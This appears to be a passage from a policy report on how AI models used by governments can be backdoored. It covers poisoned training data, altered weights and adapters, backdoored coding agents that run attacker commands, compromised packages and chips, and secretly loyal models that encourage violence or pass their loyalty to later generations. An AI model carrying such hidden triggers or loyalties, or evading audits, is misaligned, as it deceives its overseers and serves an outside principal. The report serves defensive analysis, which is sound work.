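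This backdoor also took far more poison than the gibberish one. The 93% result required about half a million poisoned documents, compared with 250. With the less effective trigger and only 2,500 documents, the largest model still issued the command in 1.4% of test cases. But that was a single training run, and the rate was only 0.8% in a run with 20 times as much poison, so neither figure is reliable. The command was a fixed piece of text that the model could memorise. Nobody in the study tried to make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each program, as the coding agent does in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack set in 2028. Hu and colleagues consider that case particularly worrying and leave it for later work.

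There is some evidence against the idea that larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) gave models a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The highest dose of poisoned data shifted the models' choices by about 19 percentage points, regardless of model size. After clean post-training, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. However, most of these models were smaller than any of Hu's, and the planted preference had no trigger. Clean training may weaken a general preference more easily than a behavior that stays dormant during that training, but neither team tested both in the same models.

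### What stands in the attacker's way

Souly, Hu and their colleagues put their poison directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely an outsider's material is to reach the training data. They studied websites that let the public add text to a page, and simulated the additions to avoid tampering with real sites. About 3.4% of the pages in a large sample allowed additions. The software that extracts text from web pages kept the added material 72% of the time, and the filters passed 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying these rates gives the share of sampled pages through which added text could reach the training data, which is 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750.

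On that basis, Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into a training set, which automated tools could do. The figure overstates the difficulty, since most of the loss comes from pages that do not allow additions, and an attacker could skip those. On the other hand, an attack on the scale of Hu's would need 2,000 times as many documents. Graf and colleagues also used one publicly documented set of filters, and large companies have their own. They examined online adverts as another route, but none of the advert text reached the training data.

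Filters of this kind look for bad writing, spam and the wrong language, not poison. Even a filter designed to find poison would have to catch nearly all of it. If 2,500 poisoned documents arrive and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 get through. Reading a sample by hand is not much help. Suppose the 260 billion tokens in Souly's largest dataset came in documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, that would be about one in a million, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. Records of where each document came from would at least narrow the search.

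Two other results suggest that better screening would not be enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can plant a backdoor once a developer adds clean data, so checking each dataset separately may miss the danger.

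Even so, Anthropic thinks the attacker's main problem is getting material into the training data, more than the number of documents required. A state targeting one ministry's system would have to hope that the right developer picked up the material and that the ministry bought that developer's model. Some developers are easier targets. Graf and colleagues note that developers who publish their data sources and filters give an attacker more useful information, and that less widely used languages have less text, so poison could make up a larger share of it. Both points could apply to a smaller country that builds a national model in its own language from open data.

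The attacker also has little control over the result. They cannot test the backdoor on the real model until the developer releases it, when it is too late to change the backdoor. Rehearsing on other models is of limited help, because success in the experiments varied greatly with the size of the model, the trigger and the later training. If the backdoor fails, the attacker may not learn why. After the DeepSeek R1 incident, outsiders who had the model's weights could not establish whether the suspected text had any effect.

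The attacker also risks exposure. Anyone can read poisoned documents on the public web, and copies may survive long after the attacker deletes them. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. Anyone who finds the documents may also learn the trigger and use it, much as an intruder took over the NSA's weakness in Juniper's firewalls. The attacker's own country may also train its models on the same pages.

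An insider with access to post-training data would spare the attacker much of this uncertainty. But an intelligence service has to recruit that insider first, and anyone it approaches may report the attempt.

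## How can model weights and software dependencies carry one?

An attacker can also alter a copy of a finished model. This involves much less guesswork than poisoning web pages, because the attacker can test the altered copy repeatedly before releasing it. The attacker still has to get the target government to use it, but a model may pass through several organisations before it reaches a government office, and any of them could alter it or unknowingly pass on an altered copy.

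### From the developer to the ministry

Suppose a ministry wants a system that drafts letters in the national language. A large company has released an open-weight model, and a smaller company fine-tunes it on text in that language. Somebody else publishes an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the weights that makes the model write in official style. A volunteer combines the adapter with the fine-tuned model, compresses the result to run on cheaper computers, and posts it on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. A contractor downloads this copy, connects it to the ministry's files and installs it. The ministry deals with the contractor and may never have heard of the others.

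| Step | What the next user trusts | What a change there could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its training data, staff and stored weights | Every later version of the model |
| Fine-tuning | The new examples and whoever chose them | Behaviour on the new task, or under a trigger that has nothing to do with the task |
| Adapter | The adapter's author | The model's behaviour whenever the adapter is in use |
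| Format conversion | The conversion software and whoever ran it | The converted copy, and the computer that opens the file |
| Public repository | That the publisher is who it appears to be and nobody has swapped the file | Everyone who downloads it |
| Contractor | Its staff, servers and software packages | The ministry's copy, and any files or systems the model can reach |

The contractor can truthfully say that a reputable company made the model, but neither that fact nor tests of the original weights show that a modified copy is safe. Researchers at ETH Zurich have produced models that behaved well at full size and badly once compressed, so the ministry needs to test the copy it will run.

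### Malicious code in a model file

Some older file formats for models can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can use this to install ordinary malware, even if the model itself is sound. Security researchers have found malicious files of this kind on Hugging Face, including in a 2025 case known as nullifAI. A newer format, SafeTensors, stores the weights as plain numbers, so opening the file does not run any code. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that this format does not protect against malicious behaviour in the weights themselves.

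Malicious files seem to be rare. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or about one in 650,000. In the main campaign, the files hid a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but the number of victims is probably lower than the title's figure, since some people download a file twice or never open it.

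The same campaign also tampered with the chat template, which comes with the model and formats each prompt before the model reads it. Changing the template can change the model's behavior without altering its weights, so a contractor who compared only the weights with the original would miss the tampering.

Security tools can find code like this because it consists of readable instructions. A backdoor in the weights contains no such instructions, so Düzgün's five cases are not evidence of how many models have one.

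### Altered copies

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed how an altered copy could take the place of a genuine model. It edited an open-weight model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then posted it on Hugging Face under a name that differed from the real publisher's by one letter. On a standard benchmark, the altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A careful user might have spotted the misspelling, but there would be no misspelling to spot if an intruder replaced the file in the publisher's own account or on the contractor's server.

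Microsoft has since planted a backdoor in an agent with a similarly small edit. Its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model, to create a sleeper agent. Such an agent behaves well until a trigger appears and then behaves harmfully, in this case by running a command of the attacker's choice. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the edit requires no further training, and the agent can still behave normally in standard safety tests. The attacker needs access to the stored weights, but a hijacked account or storage system could provide it, so a government that trains its own model faces this risk too. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

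An exact copy is easy to check with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Any change to the file produces a different hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the genuine file, the contractor can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two in minutes. But the ministry in the example does not want an exact copy. Fine-tuning, merging an adapter and compression all change the file for legitimate reasons, so its hash would differ from the original's whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

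Someone then has to compare the weights and judge whether the changes look right. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot its edits when asked to look for them. Pogorelec explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places. The comparison will probably reveal less if the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. The comparison also requires a clean original, which a signature cannot guarantee, as the SolarWinds updates showed. The survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that records of a model's history do not establish that it behaves safely either.

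### Fine-tuned coding agents

Governments that want their own programming assistant may start with a model that someone else has fine-tuned for programming. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned training datasets and poisoned copies of models can let an attacker run programs on the user's computer. Three of them also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study that measured how well such an attack works.

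The attacker in the study fine-tunes an open-weight model for programming and publishes it as an improvement. The attacker completely controls the training, but not who downloads the model or which coding tool it runs in. The researchers used two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These have 4 billion and 9 billion weights, so they are small enough for people to run on their own machines. The researchers tried backdoors that deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or gave the attacker remote access.

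On tasks like those in the training data, the backdoors worked in 86% to 100% of trials. On five open-source projects that the models had not trained on, the average success rate was 33% to 63% with the smaller amount of poisoned data and 84% to 95% with twice as much. The models almost never took the harmful action without the trigger. Even the smaller amount was a far larger share of the training data than an outsider could hope to contribute by posting web pages.

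Adding the backdoor made the models worse at programming, which might have put users off. The researchers then trained them further on ordinary programming tasks, rewarding them for success. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks, one of command-line tasks and the other of real software problems to fix.

| Model and benchmark | Original | With backdoor | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
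| 4 billion weights, command line | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion weights, repairs | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion weights, command line | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights, repairs | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The extra training hardly affected the backdoor, whose success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. Syros and colleagues write that the compromised models can outperform the clean ones, giving victims a reason to adopt them. On these averages, only the smaller model did so, and on only one benchmark. The larger model recovered little, although its results are better without the tasks on which it ran out of time. The clean models had no extra training and might have improved just as much with it, but a user choosing between the original and the compromised version would see only that the compromised one scored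 higher.

The attack's success depended very much on the coding tool. In Anthropic's Claude Code, which the researchers had used to build the poisoned examples, the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. Those rates fell to 74% and 77% in a tool called Pi, and to 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers could also tie the backdoor to Claude Code, in which case it never worked in Pi. A government that tested such a model in one tool and used it in another could therefore miss the backdoor.

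The researchers had trained the models to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it, which a watchful user might notice. But few people read all of an agent's reasoning, and in the paper's example the final reply mentions only the task the user asked for. The study also covers just two small models. Size made no consistent difference between them, but the largest of Hu's models was by far the most vulnerable, so it is hard to predict how the much larger models that governments use would respond.

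### Adapters

Adapters are popular because they are small. Part of a model's weights might form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or nearly 17 million. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, leaves that grid unchanged and stores two narrow ones, for instance 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the narrow grids gives a full-sized grid of adjustments, which the software adds to the original. The two narrow grids hold about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the original.

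That is enough to hold a backdoor. Syros and colleagues used adapters to plant their backdoor, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also found that poisoned training data could reliably plant one in an adapter. Public repositories host hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, and according to that study, people often install them after only a quick check. Once an adapter is merged into a model, the result is a single set of weights like any other, so the contractor in the example might not know that the model had ever included an adapter.

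An adapter that is still a separate file is easier to examine because it contains only the changes to the model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones with 100% accuracy on three models of 2 to 3 billion weights. Their detector was trained on known poisoned adapters, so it might miss one that an intelligence service made to look different. A clean adapter also gives no protection if the underlying model is compromised.

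### Where a model comes from

A publisher's nationality can be a poor guide to where a model's weights came from, so buying only from companies in friendly countries may not avoid these risks. In *Models don’t have passports*, a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 were built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, 10 on Nvidia's own and nine on Llama weights from the American company Meta.

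One Nvidia model in the Cisco study started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had further trained on answers from R1. Nvidia discloses this in its documentation, but a buyer who looked only at the company's name would not know. CrowdStrike found R1's biases in another model trained on R1's answers. The Cisco study did not test whether the Nvidia model has them too, and that model's later training may have removed them.

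Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company retrains and renames it. VAIL's test compares how models respond to the same inputs. For each Nemotron model, the team found the 100 most similar other models in a catalogue of 1,159, about 15% of which were Qwen models. If ancestry made no difference, about 15 of those 100 should have been Qwen. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen, an average of 28 were Qwen, compared with 20 for those built on Nvidia's own weights and four for those built on Llama. Cisco's test, which compares model weights in a smaller catalogue, put the three groups in the same order.

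Individual models varied widely around these averages, from 0 to 54 for those built on Qwen and from 1 to 38 for those built on Nvidia's own weights. A score of 20 could easily come from either group, so VAIL's test could not establish the origin of a single undocumented model. Similarity can also have innocent causes, such as shared training data. The study presents its tests as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

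American models have also influenced Chinese ones. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of training their models on huge numbers of answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The accusation is of copying, not sabotage. If it is right, some of Nvidia's models descend from Chinese models that learned partly from American ones.

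The label can also exaggerate the danger. If a ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, the publisher may have no way to see the ministry's data, change the model or switch it off. An American model that runs on the supplier's servers may let the supplier do all three. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend asking separately who made the weights and who controls the running system.

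### What US evaluations of Chinese models found

Chinese open-weight models are already common in American business. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of this use is hard to track because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. During the seven-month inquiry, the committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

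In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents based on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

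All of these weaknesses showed up in ordinary tests. CAISI did not report a planted backdoor, but it tested ability, security and censorship and did not search for hidden triggers. The agents' tendency to follow planted instructions may be the more urgent problem, since an attacker who can give such an agent a document to read may be able to redirect it without a backdoor.

More recent government findings leave the question open. The House committees report that NIST judged a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to be the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber attacks, but that finding is about the model's skill, not whether it contains a backdoor. The committees also warn that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which could be true of a model from any country. The committees have an interest in promoting American alternatives, which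 their report recommends, but the report also has a classified annex, so they may have evidence that the public has not seen.

### Compromised software packages

Even a sound model needs other software to run. Agent frameworks, the programs that connect models to tools, rely on dozens of packages that other people maintain, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Most come from PyPI, the public library for the programming language Python. Whoever controls a package can usually run code on every computer that installs it.

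In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a component of PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to train models. Computers installing the test version of PyTorch fetched the malicious package instead of the real component. It collected passwords and login keys, and people downloaded it more than 2,300 times in the five days before PyTorch's maintainers dealt with it. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

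Two years later, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated system that builds Ultralytics, an image recognition package. They added a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The package had about 60 million downloads in total, though far fewer people installed the bad version, which was available for about 12 hours. The maintainers removed that version, but two more malicious releases appeared within days because the attackers still had a working login.

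AI agents can also help such attacks spread. According to Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026), a company blog post, a malicious program began spreading between code projects on 1 June 2026. It activated when a developer opened an infected project in an editor whose AI agent had access to files and logins. On 5 June, GitHub, which hosted the projects, disabled 73 of Microsoft's in under two minutes. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an October attack in which a malicious extension used the name of Claude Code and gave its makers lasting remote access to victims' computers.

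The most recent case, in November 2026, involved Microsoft's package for building agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases on PyPI stole logins for Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub's build system. The theft began as soon as Python started, even if the user never ran an agent.

There is no sign that any of these attackers altered a model, but a stolen login may give an attacker access to a company's stored weights or training data. A state could use that access to make the kind of edit Microsoft demonstrated, and removing the malicious package afterwards would not restore the weights.

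Attacks that hit everyone who installs a package tend to be discovered quickly. A state interested in one ministry could be more patient, as someone was with XZ Utils, a compression program found in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 he released a version with a backdoor that could have given him control of a great many servers. Five weeks later, before most systems had installed that version, a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund found the backdoor while investigating why his logins were taking half a second too long. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was or whether he worked for a government.

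## Can the chips be compromised?

A model's answers depend on the computer it runs on as well as on its weights. Researchers have changed a model's answers by tampering with the computer, without changing the model's file. However, they did this by breaking into the machine or exploiting a flaw in it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any AI chip left the factory with a backdoor.

### From design to data centre

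Engineers at a company such as Nvidia describe a chip's circuits in a specialised language, and software converts this into a layout of billions of tiny switches called transistors. To save time, the engineers license ready-made components from other companies and may not see everything inside them. A factory then prints the layout onto silicon. Another plant packages the chip with its memory, and a manufacturer builds it into a server. The server also contains many smaller chips with firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls it beneath the operating system. The data centre will update this firmware for years.

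| Stage | Main companies | What tampering could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US); Huawei (China) | Every chip of that design |
| Licensed components | Arm (UK), Synopsys (US) | Every design that includes the component |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | A whole production run or selected batches |
| Memory and packaging | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US), TSMC | The chip's memory and connections |
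| Servers and firmware | Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan), Supermicro and AMI (US) | The machine around the chip |
| Data centre | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US), smaller cloud companies | Any machine in the building, at any time |

The United States has far more opportunity to tamper with the most advanced AI chips than China does, because American companies design nearly all of them. China would have to recruit someone at an American or Taiwanese company, or tamper with the cheaper parts of a server, some of which come from Chinese factories. Most other governments control no stage of the supply chain except perhaps the data centre.

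### Trojans, backdoors and flaws

Hardware engineers often distinguish trojans from backdoors. A hardware trojan is a malicious change that someone makes to a circuit without the designer's knowledge, for instance at the factory. A backdoor is a weakness that the designer builds in deliberately, as Crypto AG did with its machines. Attackers can also exploit accidental flaws. The maker will usually help to fix these, but a buyer cannot expect the same help with a backdoor that the maker put there.

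It can be hard to tell whether a backdoor found in a chip was put there deliberately. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a military-grade chip that gave access to sensitive information. Others thought it was an innocent leftover from testing.

Academics built hardware trojans well before the current AI boom, though none of the three experiments described here involved an AI chip. In 2008, a team at the University of Illinois altered a processor design so that it secretly ran malicious services. In 2013, researchers at the University of Massachusetts and elsewhere showed that they could weaken a chip's random number generator without changing the visible layout of its circuits. In 2016, a University of Michigan team built a tiny trojan that gave an attacker full control of a processor. They thought that a single factory employee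 could plant one and that practically no existing test would find it.

The best-known public accusation has not been substantiated. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards that reached Apple, Amazon and the US government. All three companies denied it, British and American security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and no one has produced one of the chips. The evidence of tampering after manufacture is stronger. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the NSA intercepting network equipment during shipping to install its own firmware.

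### Why inspection is hard

Nvidia's Blackwell chip, released in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. Factories test every chip for manufacturing faults, which occur at random, but someone who plants a trojan can choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include. Trying every input is not feasible even for a small part of the chip. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years.

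An inspector can also grind a chip down and photograph each layer, but this destroys the chip. X-ray imaging avoids this but is slow. In 2019 the developers of one X-ray method hoped eventually to scan a square 0.3 millimetres wide in under an hour, at low resolution. At an hour per square, scanning Nvidia's largest chip of the time, which measured 815 square millimetres, would have taken about a year.

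How much one inspection reveals depends on where the tampering took place. If someone altered the design, every chip has the trojan, and a thorough study of one could expose it. But if someone altered only 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, an inspector who destroyed 100 chips from the delivery would have about a one in ten chance of including an altered one. The inspector also needs a trustworthy layout to compare the chip with, and the buyer normally doesn't have one. Even the official layout wouldn't expose a designed-in backdoor, because the layout would include it.

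### A clean model can give wrong answers

In the simplified cooking model, the weight b links lighthouses to rhyme. Suppose both of the model's weights are zero in the file, so the model never rhymes. A ministry checks the file's hash and confirms that the file is genuine. The server then copies the weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. If an intruder changes b to 5 in that memory, the model will rhyme whenever a lighthouse comes up, even though the file still passes the check. A chip that multiplied wrongly could have the same effect without any change to b.

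The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains that in 2025 the researchers used electrical interference to alter data they had not directly accessed in an Nvidia graphics card's memory. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that changing a single bit, a 0 or a 1, cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can matter this much because computers store a model's numbers in a form of scientific notation, and a change to the exponent can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

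This flaw was accidental. Osborne writes that no software patch can fix it, but Nvidia advised customers to switch on the memory's error correction, which can repair a single wrong bit. The damage would also be obvious, since a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories would get 0.1% right by guessing.

Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two teams later went further with the same kind of flaw and took full control of the computer that housed the graphics card. Their attacks worked only if a memory protection was off, as it was by default.

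### The research that CNN reported

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a subtler attack that left the model's answers plausible. Lyngaas (2026) first reported it for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Eclypsium altered the weights of a running model, which raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

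The attack required a good deal of access. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the CNN story, explains that the attacker had to get into either the server's data processing unit or its management controller. The data processing unit handles network traffic and can read and change the machine's memory, while the management controller is a small computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. Certain protections also had to be off. Eclypsium had therefore shown what an intruder could do to a model on a poorly protected server, but had not found a hardware trojan or a designed-in backdoor in Nvidia's chips.

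Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Eclypsium thinks other companies' hardware is vulnerable too. It sells firmware security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

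A false estimate about Taiwan could do real harm. Kalaycı mentions a mistaken American intelligence report from the spring of 2026, written with the help of AI, that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship. An analyst who suspected tampering might find no trace of it. The stored model file would still match its hash, and restarting the model would replace the altered weights with clean ones. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls this an "integrity gap" between the model the owner checked and the one answering.

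An intruder who controlled the firmware could make the change again after each restart. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's server management firmware to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that it was the first flaw of this type on the list. Nvidia's security team has shown that weaknesses in management firmware could let an attacker compromise the whole server. Rented machines carry a further risk. Eclypsium found in 2019 that malicious firmware could remain on a cloud server after it passed from one customer to the next.

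### China's accusation against Nvidia

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, giving it less computing power than its best chips to comply with American export rules. In July 2025 the US government said it would let sales resume after a three-month ban. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called the risk of backdoors in the H20.

The regulator published no technical evidence. It noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to have location tracking, and cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches", and argued that building them in would help hackers. Within weeks, Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20.

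China had another reason to discourage H20 sales, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The case against the H20 is also much weaker than the early case against Dual_EC_DRBG, because nobody has publicly identified a comparable weakness in the chip. But Nvidia can't easily prove its denial, because customers can't read all of the chip's firmware or compare the chip with a complete design.

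### Location checks

The proposals that worried the Chinese regulator are still before Congress. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to stop smugglers taking them to China. By 12 November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet it. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not comment.

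Nvidia itself will now require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, assesses whether location checks work well enough to justify their cost.

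One proposed method checks how far away a chip is by timing its answer to a message from a server whose location is known. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. The chip identifies itself with a secret key that its owner cannot copy.

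This check does not require the ability to turn the chip off. But the buyer has to accept a key it cannot read and regular messages to a server that a foreign company or government may control. The buyer may be unable to rule out that the same channel could carry a command. The terms can also change after the sale. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and made it compulsory for some of them a year later. Statements by American politicians also gave some basis for the suspicion about shutdowns. In May 2025 Foster was planning legislation that would stop chips without the right export licence from starting up.

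### Would a state bother?

A hardware trojan is a poor way to give a model a particular bias. An attacker has to plant it before the chip is made, often years before anyone knows which model will run on it. The circuit handles numbers whose meaning differs from one model to the next, so it could not easily detect a question about Taiwan. It would be better suited to stopping the chip, leaking a key or giving an intruder access to memory.

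Inserting a hardware trojan would also be risky for the attacker. TSMC and Nvidia could lose customers around the world if anyone discovered it, so the attacker would probably have to deceive or coerce the two companies. A trojan in a popular design would also end up in the attacker's own data centres. Targeting a chip made for a single country, like the H20, would reduce that problem, which may be one reason Chinese officials worry about the H20.

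Most states have easier options than compromising a chip. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, describes the computer running the model as the easiest target, which attackers can reach through its operating system and drivers. An intruder who gets that far may be able to alter the weights without touching the firmware. A stolen login to the company that stores the model could also be enough. An attacker can retry either method if it fails, but can't correct a mistake in a finished circuit.

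Firmware is a more plausible target than the circuits because an attacker can change it after delivery, once they know which model the server runs. Unlike a poisoned model, malicious firmware would also remain on the server if a government replaced a suspect model with a clean one, and it could then alter the new model.

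## Could a model be made loyal to a rival without a trigger?

This may be possible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it. Researchers have trained small models to favour a particular politician in certain conversations, which goes a little beyond an ordinary backdoor. A model that served a rival in all its work would need better judgement than those models had, and whoever planted the loyalty would need precise control over the model's goals. That person might also come from the model's own country.

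### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term "principal" for the actor that a secretly loyal model serves. It counts a loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to the people who run, audit or use the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the research group Forethought's summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose. A model with an openly declared bias does not count as secretly loyal, and Kwon and colleagues think public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with that kind of bias.

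Suppose an egg company tampers with the cooking model from the earlier example. With an ordinary backdoor, the model recommends the company's eggs whenever someone mentions a lighthouse. A secretly loyal model would judge for itself when a recommendation might help the company, so the company would not have to plan for each situation in advance. The model might play down a salmonella outbreak, suggest an omelette to someone who had asked about beans, and give fair advice to anyone who seemed to be a journalist.

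The two versions differ in how widely the hidden behaviour activates and how freely the model chooses what to do. Kwon and colleagues use these as the two dimensions of their scheme.

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow trigger | An ordinary backdoor: an agent issues one harmful command when the trigger appears | The model works normally until it receives a signal, then helps the rival however it can |
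| The model judges when to act | The model adds the same flaw to any program that seems to be for the army | The model looks for ways to help the rival in all its work |

Banerjee and Aarne are mainly worried about a model that is loyal to a rival and needs no trigger. A backdoor will do what the attacker thought would be useful when planting it, but a loyal model could respond to a crisis that nobody had foreseen. The attacker would also not need to get a trigger to a model on a secret network.

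### The nearest thing so far

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user already held extreme views that would help a certain politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act on them, even violently. In other conversations it was supposed to behave normally.

Each model gave the encouragement in about 70% of 200 test conversations. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user did not hold such views, and at most 1% when the views favoured a different politician. Another language model graded the conversations. In a hand check of 50, its only errors were five conversations wrongly marked as showing loyalty, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

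An ordinary backdoor, trained under matched conditions, worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The model learned the loyalty much more slowly, which Lamerton and Roger attribute to the greater complexity of the behaviour. One variant also encouraged extremism on behalf of politicians other than the intended one in 19% of conversations. These were mostly politicians similar to the intended one, so the variant seems to have learned loyalty to a political camp.

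These models did not need a fixed phrase, but they did only one kind of thing, and only in a particular kind of conversation. They were much closer to models with an ordinary backdoor than to a model that looks for opportunities everywhere.

### Passing a loyalty on

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and his colleagues imagine the head of an AI company gradually replacing its engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the one after it. The armed forces eventually buy systems descended from them. No other human needs to know about the loyalty. If a government became suspicious of one model and replaced it with the company's next one, the new model would have the same loyalty.

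The argument depends on five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An attacker can give a model the general aim of serving someone | Only narrow versions, in small models |
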